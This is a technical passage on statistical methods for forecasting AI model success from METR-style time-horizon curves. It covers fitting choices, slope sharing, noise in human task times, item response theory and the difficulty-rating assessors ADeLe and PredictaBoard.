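where $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded. The weight $w_i$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a task in a family of $n$ tasks, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Apart from its sign and scale, the sum is the log score, so METR is choosing the curve with the best weighted log score on the tasks it already has.

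The curve can also be written as $p = \sigma(a - \beta\log t)$, where $a = \beta\log h$ sets its level. Differentiating the expression in brackets with respect to $a$ gives $S_i - p_i$, and differentiating it with respect to $\beta$ gives $-(S_i - p_i)\log t_i$. At the maximum, the weighted sums of both are zero:

$$\sum_i w_i(S_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(S_i - p_i)\log t_i = 0$$

The first equation makes the model's average predicted success equal its average observed success. The second makes the curve match the observed trend in success with task length. Together they imply that the average log length of the tasks solved is the same in the predictions as in the data. A curve that was too flat would violate the second equation, because it would predict too many successes on long tasks and too few on short ones.

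Both averages use the family weights. Suppose a model solves all 16 tasks in one family and fails four tasks that each form their own family. It has solved 80% of the tasks, but its weighted success rate, which the curve matches, is 50%. If a new set of tasks contains many similar ones, the average forecast could therefore be too high or too low, even if the model performs exactly as before.

The equations also don't guarantee calibration at each task length, because errors at different lengths can cancel in both sums. For example, Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones, which no smooth curve with two parameters can reproduce.

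A least-squares fit loses even the guarantee for the average. It minimizes the squared gaps between $S_i$ and $p_i$, which changes the first equation to

$$\sum_i w_i(S_i - p_i)\,p_i(1-p_i) = 0$$

The extra factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but only about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%, so errors on very easy tasks hardly count. Suppose a model solves 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, with equal numbers of each. An analyst fits a curve that is too steep, with the odds of success fixed at 55 times as high on short tasks as on long ones. The log-likelihood fit predicts 97.6% and 42.4%, which average to the correct 70%. Least squares predicts 98.2% and 49.4%, which is closer on the long tasks but averages 73.8%, too high overall. If the curve had the right shape, both methods would approach the same answer with enough data.

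### One curve, a shared slope or separate slopes

An analyst with results from several models can fit one curve to all of them, give each model its own level but a shared slope, or give each model its own level and slope. METR's standard method is the last of these. In an invented example, a strong and a weak model each attempt 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, all weighted equally.

| | Strong, short | Strong, long | Weak, short | Weak, long |
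|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success | 98% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| One curve | 89% | 35% | 89% | 35% |
| Own level, shared slope | 96% | 52% | 82% | 18% |
| Own level, own slope | 98% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The single curve is calibrated for the pool, where short tasks have a success rate of 89% and long ones 35%. But its forecasts are on average 12 points too low for the strong model and 12 points too high for the weak one. It also has lower resolution, 0.073 compared with 0.088 for the other two fits, because it merges the results of models with different abilities.

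With a shared slope, each model's average is exactly right (74% for the strong model and 50% for the weak one) because each has its own level equation. The slope equation holds only for the two models together, so each forecast is off by about 2 points. Separate slopes remove these errors here because there are only two lengths, and two parameters can fit any two success rates.

A better match to past results may not carry over to new tasks. The strong model solved 49 of the 50 short tasks. If it had solved 47, its fitted slope would have fallen by 29%, to almost exactly the weak model's. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck, and a shared slope would change less because it is also fitted to the weak model's results.

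Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives some reason to expect similar slopes across models. It starts from the idea that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain a very hard step. Hilton represents this as a contest in which the model and the task each get random numbers, with more for longer tasks, and the highest number wins. If the model gets $n_M$ numbers and the task gets $n_T$, the model wins with probability $n_M/(n_M+n_T)$. If $n_T$ is proportional to the time the task takes a human, this is METR's curve with a slope of 1 for every model.

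Hilton then ran METR's code on its 2025 data. Across 14 models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, while the 50% horizons ranged from about two seconds to an hour. The slopes were mostly a little below 1, which Hilton would expect if the human times were noisy. The contest leaves out the possibility that a model fails on an easier step, so it is only a rough argument for a shared slope, and tests on held-out tasks are more informative.

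### Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

A steep logistic curve gives very short tasks a success probability close to 100%, but models occasionally fail even trivial tasks. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of easy tasks. A forecast of 90% gets an average log score of 0.325, and a forecast of 99.9% gets 0.692, more than twice as bad. The Brier score rises by only 11%, from 0.090 to 0.0998. Fitting with the log score therefore strongly favors curves that avoid near-certain forecasts, and the only way to avoid them without lowering the whole curve is to make it flatter.

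The flattening also affects the forecasts for long tasks. METR tested this in a note of March 2026 by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Taking it as exactly 2 hours implies a slope of about 0.92, which gives these forecasts:

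| Human time | Real results ($h$ = 12 hours, $\beta$ = 0.6) | No failures under 15 minutes ($h$ = 9 hours, $\beta$ = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 18% |

The two curves are almost the same at 4 hours and differ most for long tasks, where METR has the least data. Only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% horizon. METR attributes this to the model being closest to the upper end of the task suite, where few results on longer tasks constrain the curve.

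In the other direction, better results on tasks the model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, as one of the method's main authors explains in a METR post on its limitations. Two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements.

Horizons at very high success rates are even more sensitive. The two curves in the table have 99% horizons of about 20 seconds and 4 minutes. METR estimates in the same post that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. Otherwise, a few broken tasks could keep every model's success rate below 99%, however capable the model was.

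### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's fit made the curves even flatter. The fit included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values. METR maximized $C$ times the weighted log-likelihood minus $\beta^2$, with $C = 10$, so the fit penalized a steep slope even if the data supported it.

The penalty did not involve the level of the curve, so the first fitting equation still held and each model's average forecast was still right. The second equation failed, so the curves predicted too much success on long tasks and too little on short ones, an error that a check of average calibration would have missed.

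The effect on the horizons depended on the model's ability. To keep the same average success, a flatter curve has to pivot around a point within the range of task lengths. Flattening the curve therefore lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon, which is above that point, and shortens a weak model's, which is below it. METR fixed the mistake by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, with larger changes for earlier models.

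### Which curve predicts held-out tasks best

In the same note, METR compared its corrected fit with several alternatives. One multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so even the shortest task has a small chance of failure. Others replace the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly, or with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times. METR also tried least-squares fits, fits that treat repeated attempts at a task as related, and methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average. Finally, it fitted a single slope for all models.

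For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave lower 50% horizons than the standard fit, and many gave higher 80% horizons. Other models' horizons generally changed less.

METR then tested how well each method predicted results that had not been used to fit the curve. For each model and task family, it refitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, predicted them, and scored the predictions by squared error and log score. Leaving out whole families matters because results on a near-identical task could reveal the outcome. The shared slope performed best on both scores. METR had also tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. It concluded that the noise added by fitting a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

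This test may have slightly favoured the shared slope. METR withheld only one model's attempts at a time, so the shared slope could still draw on other models' results on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian withheld each family from all models at once and reached almost the same conclusion. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 combinations of score and weighting. The exception was a score for decisions near the 50% threshold, with all tasks weighted equally. (Their own fits, which let difficulty rise unevenly with human time or differ between tasks of the same length, did better still.)

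The evidence therefore favours a shared slope, which no longer matches each model's own trend exactly but gives better forecasts on new tasks. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that sharing the slope lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 and raises the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 96. A shared slope would be worse for a model whose success rate really does fall unusually fast or slowly as tasks get longer, but the current suite has too few tasks to identify such a model reliably.

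### Few tasks lie near the crossing point

Tasks near the 50% crossing point give the most direct evidence for a horizon, but METR has few such tasks for the best models. Critics of the original suite pointed out that only 14 of its 170 tasks took humans between one and four hours, a range that included the leading models' horizons for much of 2025. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a horizon noticeably, and a developer could get them by training on similar tasks.

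Six attempts at one task give much less information about a model than single attempts at six different tasks, because a model's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of attempts by one model at one task were either all successes or all failures. The shared-slope curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

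In the post on limitations, METR's researcher agreed that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and urged readers to take the error bars seriously. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He argued that the method aimed to measure growth over several years, during which horizons rose by several orders of magnitude, and that this does not require a precise horizon for any one model. This reasonably defends the growth estimate but doesn't help someone who needs the probability that a particular model will complete a four-hour task.

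METR has since enlarged the suite. METR (2026) reports that the number of tasks of at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, and that the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

Horizon estimates for the strongest models are still sensitive to a handful of tasks. When METR excluded the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model's high scores on five machine-learning research tasks explained almost all of the drop. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and since May 2026 it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

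### Noise in the human times

The curve treats each human time as exact, but the times are rough. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

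Random errors in recorded task times make success appear to fall more slowly with length than it really does. Some tasks recorded at 8 hours really take 3, and models solve these more often than true 8-hour tasks. Some tasks recorded as short are really longer, and models solve these less often than truly short ones. The flatter curve lowers 80% horizons and raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to be recorded among the longest if its error was upwards.

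Another bias works in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues point out that counting only successful human attempts makes tasks look shorter, particularly long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They considered the human times for long tasks more likely to be too low. This bias directly affects only tasks with human timings, which most of the longest tasks now lack.

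METR tried two corrections for random errors in the human times. Capping all human times at 8 hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other correction, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The values before correction are calculated from METR's corrected values and percentage changes.

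| Fit | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |

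The correction brings the 50% horizons much closer together, and the shared-slope fit changes least. This suggests that part of the original disagreement came from how each method responds to noise. But the corrected values are very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the standard fit's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

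Whether a forecaster should correct for noise depends on how they will measure new tasks. If the new human times contain the same kind of error, the flatter curve is the right one, because it describes how success varies with error-prone times. The noise still reduces resolution, since it mixes easier and harder tasks at the same recorded length. A correction makes sense if the forecaster knows the lengths of new tasks more accurately than METR knew the lengths of its own.

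The new times also have to come from the same kind of person. METR's timings mostly describe skilled people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues in one of METR's own code repositories. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. On the curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the maintainer's time gives a 95% chance of success and the contractor's time gives 77%. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

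## Allow for tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

A curve based on human time gives the same forecast for every task of the same length, even if some are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model attempts many tasks that each take a person one hour, and it has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half. As in Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, forecasting 50% for every task is calibrated, but it has 0.16 less resolution than forecasting each task's own chance, so the expected Brier score is 0.25 instead of 0.09. No curve based on length alone can recover that resolution.

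Item response theory (IRT) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. It can recover much of the missing resolution for tasks that other models have already attempted. For new tasks, it mainly makes the curve more accurate, though for the strongest models the improved curves barely differ from METR's shared-slope curve.

### Give each task its own difficulty

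IRT comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions. The simplest version gives model $j$ an ability $a_j$ and task $i$ a difficulty $d_i$, and the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(a_j - d_i)$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no forecast. METR's shared-slope curve is the special case in which difficulty is exactly $\beta \log t_i$, where $t_i$ is the task's human time. A more flexible fit treats human time as a covariate, which means that it predicts difficulty only in part:

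$$d_i = \beta \log t_i + e_i$$

The term $e_i$ is how much harder the task is than its length suggests. The analyst usually assumes these terms are normally distributed around zero and estimates their spread together with the abilities and the slope.

Suppose a second model of equal ability has already attempted each of the one-hour tasks once. Of the tasks it solved, 90% are easy, so the first model's chance of solving one of them is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Its chance on a task that the second model failed is 18%. These forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.148, so using one earlier attempt per task recovers about 0.10 of the missing 0.16. If no model has attempted a task, the fit can use only the task's human time, and the forecast is 50% again.

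Human time also helps with tasks that every model has failed. Results alone show that such a task is hard but not how hard. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulties from results alone, so it left out any Cybench cybersecurity task that no model had solved. Using human time as a covariate gives the fit a reasonable starting value for these tasks.

Liu and colleagues also measured how closely difficulty follows human time. On METR's original 170 tasks, a straight line relating estimated difficulty to the logarithm of human time had an $R^2$ of 0.81. This is a strong relationship, but the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. Human time can predict difficulty well across that range and still be a poor guide to which of two one-hour tasks is harder.

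According to *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a task's estimated difficulty may reflect not only the work involved but also how strictly the task is graded, how familiar it is and whether it is feasible at all. The paper's fit, which gives each task a single difficulty, reached an AUROC of 0.937, but on the same attempts it was fitted to. The paper's main aim is to predict difficulty for tasks that no model has attempted, which is harder.

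### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Variation in difficulty also changes the shape of the success curve. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 2, so its odds of success on a typical task of $t$ minutes are $(60/t)^2$. Suppose also that, at every length, half the tasks are as hard for the model as typical tasks three times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a third as long. At one hour, the odds are 9 for the easier half and 1/9 for the harder half, which correspond to the success rates of 90% and 10% in the opening example.

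| Human time | Easier half | Harder half | Random task | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 64% | 82% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 31% | 64% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 69% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 1% | 18% | 6% |

The random-task column is the average of the two halves. It falls much more slowly than the typical-task column because the model starts to fail the harder half at much shorter lengths than the easier half, which spreads the decline over a wider range of lengths. A logistic curve through the 50% and 80% points of the average would have a slope of about 1.05 instead of 2.

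An 80% horizon can therefore mean two things. In this example, it is 30 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 16 minutes for a task drawn at random from all those of its length. The 50% horizon is the same in both cases because, at that length, the easier half of the tasks raises the average success rate as much as the harder half lowers it.

A forecaster who knows only a task's length should use the random-task curve, which is calibrated for such tasks. The typical-task curve would be 16 points too high at 30 minutes and 16 points too low at two hours. It is right only if the forecaster also knows that the task is about as hard as others of its length.

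### How far apart the two horizons are

Moss (2026), in the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the spread of difficulties in METR's data by fitting a Bayesian IRT model, which starts from prior assumptions about every unknown and updates them with the results. Average difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, but one standard deviation of difficulty not explained by length was equivalent to multiplying task length by about 4.7. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore as hard as a typical task of nearly five hours, and one that is two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task of about 22 hours.

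In this fit, the typical-task and random-task 80% horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten, and by more for some models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical-task horizon was 21 minutes and the random-task horizon was 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figures to be typical-task horizons and concluded that they overstated what models could do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

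Two people who work on METR's estimates disagreed in the comments. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR's 80% horizons are closer to the random-task meaning. METR fits each curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, easy or hard, and never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of that length. For a model Kwa believed was Claude Opus 4.5, Moss gave a typical-task horizon of about 110 minutes and a random-task horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

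Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note on curve fitting, agreed with Kwa. He argued that when a fit ignores differences in difficulty, the shape of its curve should still reflect them. His own Bayesian fit calculates the random-task horizon explicitly, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, not a tenth of them. He suspected that Moss had overestimated the spread in difficulty by counting errors in the human times as part of it. Moss then conceded that METR's figures were not typical-task horizons, but doubted that they were random-task horizons either, since calculating those properly requires averaging over the spread.

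Kwa is right about what METR's method measures. In the example above, METR would observe the success rates in the random-task column and fit its curve to them. The fit would be imperfect because the average of several steep logistic curves is not logistic, but some evidence suggests that the error is small. In its March note, METR (2026) also estimated success rates with a local regression, which follows the observed rates at each length without assuming a particular curve. The reported results imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 70 minutes from the standard fit. This is only one model, but a tenfold overstatement would have been easy to see in this comparison.

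Barry's suspicion also looks plausible. METR puts the standard deviation of the error in an estimated human time at a factor of about 2.9. If that is correct, such errors account for 46% of the variance behind Moss's factor of 4.7 on tasks that nobody has timed, and removing them would reduce the factor to about 3.1.

A factor of 4.7 also can't produce a tenfold gap by itself if difficulties are normally distributed and every task has the same slope. The gap would be largest with the steepest possible slope, where the model always solves tasks below some difficulty and never solves harder ones. Its typical-task 80% horizon would then equal its 50% horizon. To solve 80% of random tasks, it would need to handle tasks 0.84 standard deviations harder than average, so its random-task 80% horizon would be shorter by a factor of $4.7^{0.84}$, or about 3.7.

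The rest probably comes from Moss's use of a separate slope for each task. On a task with a very shallow slope, even a capable model has a substantial chance of failing, which lowers the average success rate. Barry pointed out in the same discussion that a fit with separate slopes also has to average over this variation. These slopes are hard to estimate from the results of a few dozen models, and Moss accepted that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on prior assumptions. The two meanings are different, but the tenfold gap between them is not well established.

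### Let difficulty rise unevenly with human time

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether a better description of difficulty improves forecasts. Their baseline, the shared-slope curve, assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Their two alternatives drop this assumption.

The spline fit replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function $f$, which can bend but never fall:

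$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Each model has its own level $\alpha_j$, but all models share the slope $\beta$ and the function $f$. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each model and did not improve on the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were separate.

The IRT fit uses the same kind of function for the average difficulty at each length, then adds two random terms, one for each family of similar tasks and one for each individual task. The size of both terms can change with human time. To forecast a new task, the fit averages the probability of success over all the difficulties the task might have, so its horizons are random-task horizons.

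Both functions are close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than its 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Within the flat stretch, human time offers almost no resolution, so a calibrated forecaster should give a 3-minute task and a 25-minute task nearly the same probability. A straight-line fit instead predicts that success declines steadily across the whole range. A 50% horizon within the flat stretch is also unstable, because a small gain in ability can move it from a few minutes to nearly half an hour.

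On a suitable scale, the abilities from the IRT fit almost exactly match METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's curve may in effect be measuring general ability on these tasks. If so, METR's figures are good for comparing models, but for some models they give the wrong task length for a 50% success rate.

### Which models the better curves help

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them and forecast the results in the fifth, so every forecast depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human. The test compares the curves but does not measure the larger gain in resolution that is possible when earlier attempts have shown how hard each task is.

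They scored the forecasts with the log score, the Brier score and two elementary scores, one for decisions at thresholds near 50% and one for decisions at thresholds near 80%. They calculated each score with three weightings: all tasks equal, all task families equal, and METR's compromise between the two. Both new fits scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures.

For each difference they also calculated 80% and 95% intervals, treating task families rather than attempts as the unit of evidence, which is appropriate because attempts at similar tasks are not independent. The agreement among the 12 measures is weaker evidence than it may appear, since they all score the same forecasts on the same tasks.

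In the Murphy diagrams, with all families weighted equally, the new fits did better than the baseline at nearly every threshold above 40%. Their advantage was less consistent at lower thresholds. Someone who assigns a task only if the model is more likely than not to succeed would therefore make slightly better decisions with either new fit.

Most of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the range where the flat stretch matters most. For some of these models, the new 50% horizon was outside METR's 95% interval. For the weakest models, the curves differed mainly on longer tasks, and for the strongest models, all three curves nearly coincided. Most of the score differences for individual models were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the case for the new fits depends on the pooled results.

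A forecaster interested in today's leading models, whose horizons are many hours long, would therefore gain little by replacing the shared-slope curve. This could change as METR adds longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay straight beyond the current limit of about 30 hours, and it might flatten or steepen again.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not predict how difficult it is for AI models. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant work. In such fields, a curve that predicts success from human time could still be calibrated, but its resolution would be low.

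### Use repeated attempts to measure the missing resolution

Repeated attempts at the same tasks show how much resolution a curve based on length is missing. In the opening example, a model that attempts each one-hour task twice succeeds both times on 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. If every task had a 50% chance, it would succeed both times on 25%. The difference, 0.16, equals the missing resolution because both are the variance of the true success probability across tasks.

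An analyst therefore doesn't need to know which tasks are easy in order to estimate how much better the forecasts could be. The estimate does require the two attempts at a task to be independent, given the task's true probability of success. If a server fault spoils both attempts, for example, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the task is hard.

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty in METR's data. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from the shared-slope curve. Some of the excess arises because some tasks are harder for all models, and the IRT fit estimates this difficulty for each task. But a task may also suit one model and not another of equal ability, so Nguyen and Fithian let a model's attempts at the same task remain correlated after accounting for the task's difficulty. This stops the fit from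 treating six nearly identical results as six independent pieces of evidence. METR tried a similar correction with the correlation set at 0.1. At that level, six attempts provide as much information about a model's success rate as four independent ones.

The correlation between attempts at the same task matters most when a forecast covers several attempts. A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, estimated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would be about 5 times shorter for a curve with a slope of 1, and about 8 times shorter for a slope of 0.8.

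Someone who multiplies single-attempt probabilities will therefore underestimate the chance of repeated success and overestimate the chance that a retry works. In the opening example, a model that has just failed a task has an 18% chance of solving it on the second attempt, not 50%.

### Success curves do not show how risk changes within a task

Variation between tasks can also create a false impression of what happens during a task. Survival analysis calls the risk of failing at a given moment, if no failure has happened yet, the hazard. Suppose that on half of all tasks a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal error, and on the other half a 10% chance. The hazard never changes within any task. The average success rates are:

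- For one-hour tasks, (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%.
- For two-hour tasks, (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41%.
- For three-hour tasks, (72.9% + 0.1%) / 2 = 36.5%.

By these averages, 50% of attempts fail in the first hour, 18% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 11% of those still remaining fail in the third. The failure rate falls because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed, not because the model becomes more reliable as it works. The successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones.

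Several analysts have read METR's curves this way. In early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord, who had earlier proposed that the hazard was constant, concluded from curves fitted to METR's data that it declines as a task goes on. In November 2026, Zhao showed that the curves can't support this conclusion. The proof assumes that the risk accumulated by time $t$ is $t^k$ multiplied by a factor that differs between tasks. The hazard falls during a task if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1.

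A METR curve with slope $\beta$ is then compatible with every value of $k$ from $\beta$ upwards. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 0.6, could come from a falling, constant or rising hazard, and more tasks of the same kind would not show which. Only a slope above 1 would rule out a falling or constant hazard. Zhao discloses that AI assistants carried out much of the derivation, but this result follows quickly from established theorems in survival analysis.

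Repeated attempts provide some of the missing information. In the example, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is 41%, the same as the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. The two chances are equal whenever the hazard is constant. More generally, succeeding twice at a task of length $t$ is as likely as succeeding once at a task of length $2^{1/k}t$. The hazard rises within tasks if the multiplier $2^{1/k}$ is less than 2 and falls if it is more than 2.

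Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. Some comparisons used only attempts from batches started at different times, to reduce the effect of shared technical faults. For GPT-5 in METR's older data, the estimated multiplier was 1.23 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45), which suggests a rising hazard. Results were similar for the four other leading models in that data.

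The newer data are less clear. Only five leading models had enough attempts in separate batches, and three of them showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed one.

The test also assumes that the spread of difficulties is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder from the start, a multiplier below 2 could mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time. The distinction matters when deciding whether to split a long task into independent shorter ones, which should help if the hazard rises within a task and hurt if it falls. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same tasks at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each.

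## Predict whether a model will succeed on a task before running it

Other models' attempts can show how hard a task is, but a new task has no attempts, and the time a human would need for it is only a rough guide. A forecaster can instead use the model's own estimate or an assessor, a separate predictor that learns from past results which features of a task go with success. An assessor learns the model's actual success rate from those results, so its probabilities should be about right on average for familiar kinds of task. Models' own estimates need no past results but are usually far too high. It is less clear which source better ranks tasks by chance of success, because the studies measure ranking in different ways.

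### Rate what each task demands

Many assessors predict a model's success directly from a task's text. Some use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text. Others are language models with extra training to make this prediction. Both kinds tend to do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) proposes a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). A language model rates each task on 18 scales, using a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three examples of each. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. For example, a story that tests whether the reader can follow another person's false belief might get a 4 for understanding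 other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Volume matters because a task can be hard even when every step is easy. If a model gets 95% of simple sums right, it will get ten out of ten right only about 60% of the time, assuming independent errors. An assessor based only on the level of arithmetic would not account for this. The assessor also uses a rating for how hard the answer is to guess, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

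The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and collected answers from 15 models in the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. These models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are several generations older than today's leading models. The researchers trained a separate assessor for each model and tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, on new tasks and on new benchmarks. These rating-based assessors predicted success better than assessors based on embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is probably because a rating of 4 for logical reasoning means the same thing in every benchmark, while topics and wording change.

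Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* reports that the method predicted results on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy is a poor measure of calibration, and it depends on the base rate. If a model solves 85% of tasks, a forecaster who always predicts success is 85% accurate.

The ratings also help explain a forecast. For each scale, the researchers define a model's ability as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

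A separate assessor for each model can learn that model's weaknesses, but only after the model has attempted many rated tasks. *PredictaBoard* cites earlier work in which many models share one assessor, so each model has to attempt fewer questions. A shared assessor also needs some information about each model. Otherwise it would be calibrated only for the pool of models as a whole, like a single success curve.

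### Compare assessors for models of different accuracy

PredictaBoard is a standard test for assessors. It contains the results of 38 open models and three versions of GPT-4o on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. It splits these questions at random into sets for training assessors, choosing between them and final testing. It also includes the open models' results on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mainly reasoning tasks, to test assessors on a benchmark they weren't trained on. Assessors may use a model's internal state as it processes the question, but not its answer.

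Because Brier scores depend on the base rate, PredictaBoard includes a rescaled version, proposed by Robert Winkler in 1994, which is 1 for a perfect assessor, 0 for one that always states the model's average success rate, and negative for anything worse. The simplest score with these properties is

$$\text{rescaled score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{calibration error}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

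where $\bar{o}$ is the base rate. (Winkler's version divides by different amounts for forecasts above and below the base rate.) A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 0.64 for a model that solves half its tasks and −0.89 for one that solves 95%.

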